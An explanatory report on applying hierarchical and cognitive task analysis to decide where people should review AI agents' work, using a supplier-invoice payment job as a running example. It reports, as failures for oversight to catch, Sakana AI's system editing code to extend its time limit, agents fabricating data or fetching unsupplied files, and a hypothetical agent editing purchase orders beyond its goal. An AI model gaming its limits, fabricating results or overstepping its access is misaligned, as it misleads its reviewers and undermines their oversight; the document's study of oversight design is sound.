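# Using task analysis from human factors to decide where people should check the work of AI agents

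## Agents, checkpoints and the question that task analysis is meant to answer

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a shell (a command line for running programs), a web browser or a payment system. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle office paperwork, and a single job can run to hundreds of steps. Nobody can usefully check every step, so whoever deploys an agent has to choose where a person will check its work. Specialists in human factors (also called ergonomics), the study of how people work with machines and systems, have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s. They use task analysis, which involves breaking a job into subtasks, each with its own goal, and looking for the ones where failure is likely or would have serious consequences. Few published studies apply task analysis directly to AI agents,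 so claims about how well it transfers still rest mostly on argument.

### Agents and their work

Definitions of an agent vary. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), most definitions describe a system that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over multiple steps, toward a goal that a user sets. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, uses a broader definition, which includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

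Most current agents run a large language model in a loop. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe how the model works out a next step, uses a tool, observes the result and bases the following step on it. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The software around the model, called the harness, determines which tools the model can use and when it must wait for a person.

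Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay the month's supplier invoices and send a summary. The agent opens the mailbox, reads forty invoices, matches each one to a purchase order, enters the payments in the bank's system, updates the ledger and writes the summary. The workflow is this whole process, from the request to the delivered result. Opening one email or submitting one payment is a tool call. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of steps in one run. The workflow stays much the same from month to month, but the trajectories differ. For example, the agent may have to chase a missing purchase order in March but not in April.

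### What counts as a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a person, the reviewer, examines the agent's plan, action or output and can approve, change or stop it. Much of what is called oversight doesn't give the reviewer that power. Zhu and Cai point out that an agent that asks for approval after it has already taken an irreversible action is notifying the reviewer rather than giving them control.

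*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a checkpoint more narrowly, as a review point during the run where execution pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. The wider definition also includes reviews after the agent has finished, because a person who rejects finished work can often still prevent its use. Checkpoints in this wider sense take five forms, shown here for the invoice case.

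| Form of checkpoint | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a proposed plan | The steps the agent intends to take, before it starts | The whole run |
| Approval of a single action | One payment, with payee, account and amount | That payment |
| Review of the finished output | The summary and the updated ledger | The ledger, and any payment the bank can recall |
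| Sampling of past runs | The trajectories of a few earlier months | The agent's instructions and permissions for later months |
| Stop requested by the agent | A question, such as which of two account numbers is right | The agent's next step |

The first two forms have opposite weaknesses. Zhu and Cai observe that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later tool call, while someone who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 could pause for approval during a run, mostly before single commands or calls. It gives the example of a programmer who asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reorganise the login part of a program and receives dozens of approval prompts. Many products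 show the reviewer little more than the raw command. A plan gives the reviewer more information, and IMDA suggests letting people edit it before the run instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

Reviewing the finished output requires only one check per run. This is soon enough when the work has no effect until somebody accepts it, as with a proposed change to a program. Devin, another coding agent in the survey by Wang and colleagues, combines an early checkpoint on the plan with a later one on the finished code. An output review tends to miss how the agent produced the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case from Sakana AI, whose "AI Scientist" system ran experiments under a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw only the results would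 have had no reason to suspect this.

Sampling past runs can catch such problems because the reviewer reads the trajectories. The computational biology team that Passi and Singh studied runs its agents on prepared tasks and reviews the outputs, traces and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents work. The team found that some apparently complete analyses relied on a shortcut or on misaligned data. Because the review happens after the run, it can help that run only if someone can still repair the damage. The reviewer's power to approve, change or stop therefore applies mainly to later runs.

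When the agent decides when to stop for review, the reviewer has nothing to do until the agent has a question. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). Requests for approval before an action made up 11%. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that its stops depend partly on difficulty. But Anthropic acknowledges that the model may not stop at the right moments. Checks that rely on the agent's questions also miss errors the agent is unaware of, such as an account number it has confidently misread.

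### Monitoring and permissions

During live monitoring, unlike at a checkpoint, the agent does not wait. A person or an automatic alarm watches the work, and someone may interrupt. Monitoring and checkpoints can substitute for each other, and Anthropic's usage data show people moving from checkpoints to monitoring. Newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift toward active supervision, but adds that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more input. In either case, an interruption depends on somebody noticing a problem in time. An alarm that halts the agent until a person has decided what to do creates a checkpoint.

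A fixed permission sets in advance what an agent may do. For example, the bookkeeper's bank might refuse any payment above a set amount, so no one has to check when the agent attempts one. Wang and colleagues found configurable limits like this in 16 of the 21 products they examined, about as many as offered approval during a run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats "least privilege" (giving an agent no more access than it needs) and human oversight as separate principles.

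In practice, a checkpoint easily becomes a permission. IMDA describes a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent in which approval to edit files lasts for the session, while approval to run a shell command can last for the whole project. The first click is a checkpoint, but it also permits later actions without another check. Wang and colleagues warn that "always allow" buttons widen an agent's authority with no mechanism for narrowing it again.

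### What task analysis offers

IMDA's guidance for deployers lists the kinds of action that deserve a checkpoint, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and any limits that users set for themselves. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agent systems, frames the design question as where to put checkpoints and how much autonomy to grant between them. Neither gives a procedure for finding where checkpoints belong in a particular workflow. Task analysis is such a procedure. It sets out the goals, steps, decisions and conditions of a job in enough detail to support a practical choice about training, interface design or the division of work between people and machines. *Task analysis methods*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, reports over 100 approaches in the literature.

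The branch of task analysis relevant here grew out of industrial automation. Annett (2003) recounts in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that new machinery in the 1950s reduced physical effort in factories but increased the mental effort of monitoring and controlling complex equipment. Time-and-motion study, the established method, suited routine manual work but could not describe jobs that were largely mental. In the 1960s, Annett and colleagues developed an alternative for training process controllers in steel and petrochemical plants. They started from goals instead of movements, because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes as circumstances change. The work of an AI agent whose trajectory differs from run to run is hard to describe as a list of actions for much the same reason.

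The argument relies mainly on two methods. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) breaks a goal into subgoals and adds plan rules that say when and in what order to pursue them. The analyst continues until they have found the sources of possible failure or judge the remaining risk acceptable (the p × c criterion, for probability times cost). Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods for identifying the cues, knowledge and judgements that skilled people use. *Cognitive task analysis* (Schraagen, Chipman and Shalin, 2000) defines it as an extension of traditional task analysis to the knowledge, thought processes and goal structures that underlie observable performance. For the invoice job, an HTA would contain the subtask "check that the invoice is genuine", and a CTA would ask an experienced bookkeeper what makes an invoice look wrong. The two methods are not sharply separated. Annett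 argues that HTA anticipated CTA, since a person needs knowledge to follow a plan rule, and *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, counts HTA among the CTA methods it found.

### How much of the work a person sees

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface other companies use to build on its models. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

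Claude, a model, made these classifications from the context around each call, and they cover a single provider. When Anthropic's staff checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Claude also had no access to reviews that customers carry out later in their own systems, and it could not reliably distinguish real work from tests. The 73% should not be read as the share of calls that a reviewer could have stopped, because it counts calls where a human was involved "in some way", which is a looser standard than a checkpoint.

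Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. It appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and use has grown since. In a later report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic notes that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a code-hosting site, has more than doubled since late 2025.

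Reviewing only irreversible calls would keep the workload small but miss some of the harm. These calls make up 0.8% of this sample, or about 8,000 calls. Engineers can roll back a faulty update to a live website, but not before customers have run into the fault, and Anthropic lists such updates among its riskier groups of actions. Reviewers may also miss a mistake made several steps before an irreversible payment, because the payment may look correct on the screen by the time it reaches them.

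### Three questions

A deployer therefore has to decide where in the workflow a person should review the agent's work, which subtasks carry the most risk, and what the agent's scope should be, meaning what it may do in each subtask without asking. These decisions may have different answers, since the riskiest subtask is not necessarily the best place for a review or the point where the agent's authority should end.

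The invoice case shows that the riskiest subtask is not always the best place for a human check. That subtask may well be reading the account number off the invoice, because a forged invoice carries the forger's account. A reviewer at that point would see a plausible document and a correctly copied number. The reviewer would do better just before payment, with the number on the invoice next to the one on file for that supplier, although they could still miss a mismatch. Alternatively, the deployer could change the scope so that the bank's system pays only accounts already on file. Copying the number would be as error-prone as before, but a forged account number would no longer lead to a payment, and the agent would need a person only when a supplier really had changed banks.

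## Hierarchical task analysis, and what it shows about an agent's work

To compare the places where a person could check the invoice job, a deployer needs a description of the work that stays the same from run to run. Hierarchical task analysis provides one as a tree of goals. Annett distinguishes a description, which lists what the worker does, from an analysis, in which the analyst looks for places where the work could fail and proposes remedies. The amount of detail depends on the problem the analyst wants to solve.

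### Goals and subtasks

An analyst states each goal as a condition that someone can check. "Each supplier has received the right amount, once, by the due date" is a goal in HTA's sense. "Process the invoices" is an activity, and an agent could do it without paying anyone correctly. Annett has the analyst ask what evidence would show success and what would happen if the goal were not met. If the people responsible for the job cannot answer, they are unclear about its purpose, and Annett doubts the validity of the whole analysis.

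An analyst can break a goal down in two ways. One is to separate the criteria for success, which for a payment are the correct payee, amount and date, and no duplicates. The other is to identify subgoals on the way to the main goal, such as matching an invoice to an order. Subgoals on the same level should not overlap, and together they should cover everything the goal above them requires.

Every subtask has an input (the circumstance that makes its goal active), an action (what the worker does to reach the goal) and feedback (the sign that the worker has succeeded). In the classic example of hammering a nail, the carpenter looks at whether the nail is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, and repeats this until it is. Annett notes that this unit applies equally to human and machine operators, so an agent's work can go into the tree without any change to the method.

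Annett thinks that analysts often underestimate problems with feedback, partly because people describe tasks as "do x" when they mean "achieve state x". An agent's tools encourage the same mistake. When the agent submits a payment, the bank's system returns a message accepting the order. The message confirms that the tool call worked but is no evidence that the account belongs to the supplier. That evidence may arrive weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. Annett warns that such delays make errors worse, as in a chemical plant where the operator changes a temperature and learns the effect only from a later lab test.

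### Plan rules

The most common plan rule is a fixed sequence of steps. A second type is a choice, in which the worker does one thing if a condition holds and something else if it does not. A third type requires the worker to pursue two or more goals at once. In Annett's example, a naval team must keep scanning for submarines while it classifies the contacts it has already found. Each type has its own typical failures, such as forgetting a step in a long sequence, applying the wrong rule at a choice, or losing track of one of two parallel jobs.

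Analysts often write these plan rules in shorthand, with ">" for "then" and "+" for "in parallel with". Huddlestone and Stanton (2016) point out in *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* that readers who rarely use the symbols may need a key, and that novice analysts tend to leave most plan rules out. That omission would matter a great deal for decisions about human review, because a checkpoint during a run is itself a plan rule. It makes one subtask wait until a person has decided something, so an analyst who lists only the subtasks has nowhere to record it.

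### Why analysts look for the largest sources of error

Breaking down a job could go on forever, so analysts need a reason to spend effort on some branches and not on others. HTA took one from Alphonse Chapanis, who wrote in 1951 about errors in systems that combine people and machines. Chapanis measured the error of a system by its variance, which expresses in squared units how widely the results scatter around the intended one. If the errors of the components are uncorrelated, their variances add:

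σ²(total) = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one accounts for most of the total. Suppose three unrelated sources of error make a month's payments miss the correct total, with typical sizes (standard deviations) of £1,000, £300 and £100. The typical error in the total is about £1,049. Halving the largest source reduces it to about £592, while removing both smaller sources reduces it only to £1,000.

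Adding the variances works only if the errors are uncorrelated, and an agent's errors may well be correlated. The same model carries out every subtask, and if it misreads a supplier's name at the start, the mistake can affect the matching, the payment and the ledger entry. When errors tend to go in the same direction, the total variance is larger than the sum, and an early subtask matters more than its own error suggests. Variance is also a poor measure of rare events such as a single large theft.

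Annett and Keith Duncan's p × c criterion, published in 1967, can handle rare events because it multiplies the probability of a failure by its cost. The analyst stops breaking down a subtask when the product is acceptably low. Often there is no data, so the analyst has to estimate both numbers. The criterion also doesn't set the acceptable level, so somebody has to choose it.

Annett adds that performance depends on the operator as well as the system, so an analysis for training complete novices needs more detail than one for experienced staff who are getting new equipment. For an agent, this implies that the probability p depends on the model and its tools. A deployer who switches models can keep the goals in the tree but has to estimate the probabilities again.

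### The seven steps

Annett sets out the procedure in seven steps, which would run as follows for the invoice job.

1. **Decide the purpose.** Here it is to find where a person should check the agent's work. An analysis meant for training a new bookkeeper would go into detail elsewhere.
2. **Agree on goals and measures with the stakeholders.** The bookkeeper may care most about paying on time and the finance director about fraud. Annett wants such differences in the open early, and warns analysts against imposing their own solution.
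3. **Choose the sources of information.** These include interviews, written procedures, error records, accident data and simulations. Direct observation reveals little about rare events, even critical ones. An agent's saved trajectories have the same weakness, since a normal month may contain no change of bank details.
4. **Collect the data and draft the tree.** The analyst asks what might happen as well as what should happen, and estimates the probability and cost of each failure.
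5. **Check the draft with the stakeholders.** If they find mistakes or omissions, the analyst returns to step 4.
6. **Identify the significant subtasks.** These are mainly the ones that fail the p × c criterion, but also any with complicated plan rules, a high workload or a need for specialist knowledge.
7. **Form hypotheses about failures and remedies, and test them if possible.** Annett regards the test as the only guarantee that an analysis is valid, and regrets that analysts hardly ever report one.

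HTA doesn't include a list of remedies, so the analyst has to supply them in the last step. Any remedy is a hypothesis. Adding a checkpoint, for example, assumes that a reviewer at that point will notice the error and stop it.

### The invoice job as a task tree

The table below shows the tree for the invoice job. Annett's numbering follows the order of description, which may differ from the order of the work.

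| Subtask | Input | Feedback that shows success |
|---|---|---|
| **0 Pay supplier invoices correctly** | The start of the monthly run | Each supplier has received the right amount, once, by the due date |
| **1 Collect the invoice** | An unpaid invoice in the mailbox | The supplier, amount, date and account number in the system agree with the document |
| **2 Match it to the order and delivery** | A collected invoice | Items, quantities and prices agree, or the agent has flagged a mismatch |
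| **3 Resolve a mismatch** | A flagged mismatch | The supplier has corrected the invoice, or the employee who placed the order has accepted the difference |
| **4 Change supplier bank details** | A request to use a different account | The account on file belongs to the supplier |
| 4.1 Read the request | The same request | The agent has the right supplier and the new account number |
| 4.2 Confirm it through a contact already on file | A request that the agent has read | The known contact has confirmed or denied the change |
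| 4.3 Write the new details | A confirmation | The supplier file shows the account that the contact confirmed |
| **5 Schedule payment** | An invoice with no open mismatch and no open request | The bank holds one order with the right payee, amount and date |
| **6 Record it** | An order that the bank has accepted | The ledger and the monthly summary agree with the bank statement |

Two plan rules connect the subtasks:

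- **Plan 0:** For each invoice, do 1, then 2. If there is a mismatch, do 3 before going on. If the invoice or a separate message asks for payment into a different account, do 4 before going on. Then do 5 and 6. If 3 or 4 fails, hold the invoice and tell the bookkeeper. Continue with other invoices while waiting for a reply.
- **Plan 4:** Do 4.1, then 4.2. If the contact confirms the change, do 4.3. If the contact denies it or does not answer, keep the old details and treat 4 as failed.

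Plan 0 contains all three types of rule. The main steps form a sequence, the mismatch and the new account require choices, and the last instruction creates parallel work, during which the agent must not pay an invoice it is supposed to hold.

In most runs, subtasks 3 and 4 never start. Annett calls such goals latent. For example, in a tree for a supermarket checkout that Annett takes from a book by Andrew Shepherd, "clean conveyor" is on the same level as "deal with customers' purchases", although the cashier does it only after a spillage. Listing latent goals helps in choosing checkpoints because a deployer who looked only at typical trajectories could overlook the change of bank details.

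### Where the breakdown stops

Some invented figures show why the analyst breaks down subtask 4 but not subtask 6. Suppose the agent records forty payments a month and gets one in a hundred wrong. The bookkeeper compares the ledger with the bank statement at the end of each month, finds any errors and spends £20 worth of time correcting each one. The expected cost is 40 × 0.01 × £20, or £8 a month.

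Requests to change bank details are much rarer, perhaps one every two months. If one in fifty of these requests puts a forger's account on file, and the company loses £30,000 each time, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.02 × £30,000, or £300 a month. A company willing to accept £25 a month per subtask would stop at subtask 6 and look further into subtask 4.

The breakdown shows that a failure in 4.2 is the most dangerous one in 4. In 4.1 the agent might misread the new account number, but the contact would probably notice if the agent repeated the number when asking for confirmation. In 4.3 the agent might mistype the number, but comparing the entry with the confirmed number would reveal the mistake. In 4.2, however, the agent might skip the confirmation, or call a telephone number given in the request and have the forger confirm it. The check suggested earlier, in which a reviewer compares the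 account on the invoice with the one on file just before payment, would then no longer help, because both would show the forger's account.

The analyst can stop here, because the source of error is clear and there are plausible remedies. A person could make the call, or the software could restrict the agent to the contact details already on file.

Stopping at 6 is safe only as long as the bookkeeper compares the ledger with the bank statement. Without that comparison, an invoice whose payment the agent failed to record would look unpaid, and the agent might pay it again the next month. If every recording error led to a duplicate payment of £2,000, the expected cost would rise from £8 to £800 a month. The cost of a failure depends on what happens elsewhere in the job, so a deployer who removes a check may have to reopen another branch of the analysis.

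### Agents that choose their own route

An agent does not have to follow this tree. It might write a script that matches all forty invoices at once, or look at the bank statement before the mailbox. The tree can still describe the agent's work, even if the agent takes a different route in every run, because an HTA tree contains goals, not actions. A script that matches the invoices is still an attempt at subtask 2, and it succeeds or fails by the same test as a clerk matching them by hand.

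Some evidence supports this reply. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 human workers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a company's web page. They used a language model to group the recorded mouse clicks, keystrokes and commands into steps, each with a stated subgoal, and then matched the steps of people and agents. The two groups shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the shared steps came in the same order. But their actions differed greatly, since people mostly worked through the visual interfaces of ordinary software, while the agents wrote programs for essentially every task, including design. The subgoals are a model's interpretation of the recordings, so broad labels could make two workflows look more alike than they were.

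Repeated runs of the same agent also vary less than the objection implies, at least on short and well-defined tasks. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with simulated tools such as email and calendars. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments, the details an agent enters into a tool. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and even the hard tasks took about three tool calls on average, so the results may not hold for today's agents or for runs of several hundred steps.

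Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict failure and called them benign. That is plausible for many arguments, such as the wording of a search. But in subtask 5 the arguments are the payee, the account and the amount, and a difference in any of them could by itself be the error. Differences in the sequence of tools were associated with failure. In conditions with very similar sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the rest. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had used every required tool.

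An agent can also take the same route every time and still do the work badly. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), answers were 82–87% correct on tasks where an agent took at most two different routes, and 41–65% correct on tasks where it took four or more. On hard tasks the pattern reversed, and 52 of the 61 cases in which a model handled a hard task consistently ended in a wrong answer. An agent could likewise go through subtasks 1 to 6 in order every month and misread the same supplier's invoices each time.

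The reply that goals stay fixed fails when the agent adds a goal of its own, as Sakana AI's system did when it tried to extend its time limit. Wang, Shao and colleagues saw agents invent data to produce a plausible result, and fetch other files when they could not read the ones the user had supplied. An invoice agent that can't read a blurred scan might similarly fill in the amount from the purchase order. The check in subtask 2 would then show a perfect match, because the agent would be comparing the order with itself. The tree does give the right test for subtask 1, which is agreement with the document. But it has no branch for "reconstruct a missing invoice", and an analyst who didn't foresee that subgoal would not have estimated its risk.

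Agents can also act outside the tree while pursuing a goal that is in it. An agent asked to resolve a mismatch could, if it had write access to the purchasing system, edit the order to agree with the invoice. The subtasks must cover everything the goal requires, but an agent's tools usually permit much more. Annett's instruction to ask what might happen helps only with possibilities somebody thinks of. To find the others, a deployer would have to start from the agent's tools and permissions and ask what harm each one allows.

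In these cases, the tree can still serve as a standard for reading trajectories. A step that serves none of the listed goals is worth checking because it could be an edited purchase order, though it may be a harmless detour. The step-matching procedure of Wang, Shao and colleagues suggests that a language model could do much of the work of matching steps to goals, although they corrected the matches by hand and used them to compare workers, not to detect misconduct.

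Vague requests pose a different problem, because they have no single tree. One of Yagubyan's tasks was "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", which can reasonably mean several things. The similarity of arguments was 0.52 on such requests, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks, and the sequences of tools also varied more. Step 2 of HTA is meant to prevent this by getting the stakeholders to agree on what counts as success. If they cannot agree in advance, a person needs to settle the goal before the agent starts, and an analyst can draw the tree only after that.

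### Direct uses with AI systems

*Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (2025) combines HTA with acted-out scenes, and notes that designers have used the method for industrial and service robots but rarely for social ones. SafeTeam, an EU-funded aviation project, and Human Tool, a 2026 framework for language-model agents, are more relevant to the question of where a person should step in.

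The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) describes a method for teams that want to introduce a digital assistant but have no human factors specialist. The team first draws an HTA of the current work, with a colour for each person or machine. It then redraws the tree with the assistant in place and discusses how the change affects everyone's workload and understanding of the situation. Finally, it lists the affected subtasks in a table, with the risks of each and possible remedies. The table has no columns for probability or cost, so the team decides how important each risk is by discussing it.

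One of the project's cases was an assistant that warns pilots of an unstable approach, in which the aircraft comes in to land with, for example, the wrong speed or path. The assistant adds the subtask "predict unstable approach". A false alarm could make the crew abandon a good landing, which has dangers of its own, and a missed warning could make a bad approach seem safe. The table also lists risks for subtasks that stay with the pilots. The pilot who monitors speed and track might become complacent because the assistant is watching too. Similarly, the bookkeeper in the invoice job might come to rely on the agent's matching and compare the ledger less carefully. A tree that includes the people's subtasks as well as the agent's makes such effects easier to see.

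The consortium developed its method alongside this case and another on air traffic control, but in 2023 it described the final version as "still untested". CORDIS's *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation*, the European Commission's summary of the project's first half, lists validation of the assistants, including simulator sessions with cockpit crews, as work for the second half. A follow-up report, the SafeTeam Consortium's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), helps practitioners choose measures of workload, trust and team performance, and lets them reuse the HTA as a starting point. SafeTeam is therefore a worked example of applying HTA to a job that involves a machine, but it provides no evidence that the resulting trees lead to better decisions about human review.

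In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have the agent draw the tree itself. Their prompt instructs a language model to divide the overall goal into tasks and subtasks, and to label each one as something the AI will carry out or the user will take part in. The model must involve the user under any of eight conditions, including when a step requires a decision, private information, a personal preference or authorisation. It then works through the tree and turns to the user at the steps labelled for their participation.

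Thirty-two people tried Human Tool, half to plan a trip and half to outline a story. Each person also did a comparable task with an ordinary assistant built on the same model, GPT-4o, where the user led the work. Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy with Human Tool and 72.7% without it. Human raters preferred the Human Tool stories more often, and the writers reported less mental effort. The reduction for the travel planners was not statistically significant.

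These results favour Human Tool as a whole, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the task tree because the system also gave the model a profile of each user and detailed guidance on how to talk to them. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether users caught the agent's mistakes, and they caution that the findings may not extend to longer or higher-stakes work. Some participants felt "carried along" by the system's strong guidance, and the researchers suggest adding light checkpoints to give users more control.

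The prompt also lacks the part of HTA that matters most for placing checkpoints: it has no p × c criterion or other estimate of failure. The eight conditions identify steps where the user has something to contribute, such as a preference or a permission, which may not be the steps where the agent is likely to go wrong. In the invoice job, a model following the prompt would probably involve the bookkeeper in a change of bank details, because that needs authorisation, but it would have no reason to flag the reading of a blurred scan. And because the agent draws the tree, any subtask it forgets, such as confirming the request through a known contact, gets no label.

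## Cognitive task analysis, and the judgements a task tree leaves out

In the invoice tree, a request to use a different account starts subtask 4, and the worker then confirms it through a contact already on file. An experienced clerk also notices, before calling, that the request looks wrong, and knows which of its reassuring details to ignore. Analysts use cognitive task analysis (CTA) to record that kind of skill.

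In *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, a report for the US Navy, Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) point out that conventional task analysis gives the type and sequence of actions but reveals little about diagnosis, judgement or sensitivity to cues. They connect this problem with automation, since machines take over the predictable tasks and leave people the ones that require inference and decisions. Someone who reviews an agent's work is in roughly the same position.

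### The critical decision method

The most widely used CTA method in health research is the critical decision method, which *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* found in 36 studies, compared with 11 for HTA. The method began with studies of fireground commanders, the officers in charge at a fire. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) reports that these experts rarely described weighing several options. A commander usually recognises a fire as a familiar type, which brings to mind a goal, a set of cues to watch and a typical response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the response, and turns to another only if the first won't work. In one rescue, the commander thought of a harness, then another standard piece of equipment, then a ladder belt, without ever comparing the three.

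A clerk who decides in this way may be unable to list rules for spotting a forged request, so the interviewer asks about a real case. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases* (Islam, Weir and colleagues, 2015) divides the interview into four phases, which might go as follows with a clerk who handles supplier payments.

1. Choose an incident. The interviewer asks for a case in which experience mattered and a less experienced colleague might have failed. Klein and MacGregor prefer incidents from the past three months, although they found that people remember critical events well after a year or more. The clerk tells the whole story, say of a request for a new account that turned out to be a forgery, with as few interruptions as possible.
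2. Build the timeline. Together they put the events in order, note what the clerk knew at each moment and mark the decision points, where somebody could have acted differently. One might be the moment when the clerk stopped to reread the email, and another the choice of whom to call.
3. Probe the decision points. The interviewer asks which cues the clerk noticed, what the goal was, what information was missing, whether an earlier case came to mind and where a novice would have gone wrong. One fire commander, for example, had ordered a crowd to move back after remembering a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned away.
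4. Ask "what if". Islam and colleagues asked infectious disease specialists how they would have responded to a different pathogen. The clerk might have to say what would have happened if the message had come from the supplier's usual address. If the clerk would then have paid, the sender's address was the cue that decided the matter.

Islam and colleagues interviewed ten specialists with an average of 18.5 years of experience. The specialists often chose to wait and watch instead of prescribing antibiotics, and they tried to imagine how other doctors on the case saw it. An analyst who built a task tree from observed actions could easily miss a decision to wait.

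The interviews can also influence what an organisation decides to automate. Klein and MacGregor wrote short case studies of how data analysts worked, for a sponsor who was considering an expert system, a program meant to reproduce an expert's reasoning. The sponsor abandoned the project after learning what the analysts' expertise involved.

A weakness of the method is that the expert picks the incident. Klein and MacGregor warn that vivid events come to mind more easily and can bias what experts choose to describe. A clerk will remember a forgery that nearly cost £30,000 better than a dull one for £400. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, an interview study of anaesthesia, replaced remembered incidents with scenarios of complex but ordinary situations that the researchers wrote from earlier observations. A company that keeps its old payment requests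 could write similar scenarios from them.

### Applied cognitive task analysis

Militello and colleagues designed applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA) for Navy course designers, who had neither the time nor the training for a full CTA. ACTA consists of three shorter interviews.

In the first interview, the task diagram, the expert breaks the task into three to six steps and marks those that need the most expertise. For a change of bank details, a clerk might list reading the request, judging whether it is plausible, confirming it and entering the new account, and mark the judging and confirming steps. The invoice tree has no subtask for judging plausibility, so even this brief interview could reveal an omission.

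The knowledge audit then covers aspects of expertise that earlier research had identified, such as noticing faint cues, keeping the whole situation in view, spotting anomalies, improvising and knowing when not to trust equipment. For each one, the expert gives an example, describes the cues and strategies involved, and explains why a novice would find it hard. A fire commander explained that two firefighters searching a smoke-filled building both stop and hold their breath to listen for victims. Novices sometimes mistake the sound of their own breathing for somebody else's.

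In the last interview, the expert works through a difficult simulated scenario and picks out the main events. For each event, the expert describes the right action, the assessment behind it, the critical cues and the likely errors. A scenario on paper is enough, since Militello and colleagues found that realism mattered little as long as the case was challenging. Giving several experts the same scenario shows where more than one response is acceptable. This is useful to know before setting up a checkpoint, because a reviewer might otherwise reject an agent's choice just because it is unfamiliar.

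The analyst combines the answers in a cognitive demands table. In the firefighting example, one difficult judgement is where to search after an explosion. Novices start at the source and work outwards, because that is the rule of thumb for most other incidents. Experts begin where they are most likely to find victims and check the building's safety data sheets to learn where dangerous chemicals may be.

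Militello and colleagues tested ACTA by teaching it to graduate students with little or no interviewing experience, in two workshops totalling about eight hours. The students consistently obtained information about experts' judgements and turned it into accurate training materials. This supports using ACTA to collect such knowledge, but the researchers did not test whether the tables help anyone decide where to put a check.

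The two methods work well together. For *Designing for implementation* (2026), Montesanti, Bradley and colleagues interviewed nine hospital staff about screening injured patients for violence by a partner. They used ACTA for the routine parts of trauma care and the critical decision method for unusual cases. They cite guidelines that call for at least three to five experts, and many accounts departments employ fewer than that.

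### How a clerk recognises a forged request

The following table shows what an analyst might produce for subtask 4. The entries are illustrative and do not come from interviews.

| Difficult judgement | Why it is difficult | Usual novice error | Cues and strategies of an experienced clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the account has changed | The rest of the invoice is correct, and the new number may be in small print | Checking the amount and the order, then copying the number | Compares the account with the one used for the last payment before reading further |
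| Judging whether the request is plausible | A forger may be writing from the supplier's real mailbox | Trusting a familiar name or an old email thread | Looks for a request just before a large payment, an unusual tone, or a bank in a country where the supplier has no business |
| Choosing whom to ask | The request offers a convenient telephone number, and the supplier file may contain a false one | Calling the number in the message | Uses a number from before the request, checks when anyone last edited it, and asks the contact to read out the new account |
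| Holding the payment under pressure | The sender threatens to stop deliveries | Paying now and confirming later | Accepts a late fee, and treats sudden urgency as another warning sign |

The third row shows a gap in the tree. Subtask 4.2 requires the agent to use a contact already on file, but a forger might first ask the company to update a telephone number, then request the new account a month later. The call would then go to the forger. An analyst who learned this from a clerk would add a subtask for changes to contact details and have to estimate its risk separately.

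The last column also helps a deployer decide who should make each judgement. An agent with access to the mailbox and the payment history can compare account numbers and dates, but if nobody has written down that a supplier's owner always telephones about money, the agent won't have that information. The deployer can then give the agent the missing information or leave the judgement to a person.

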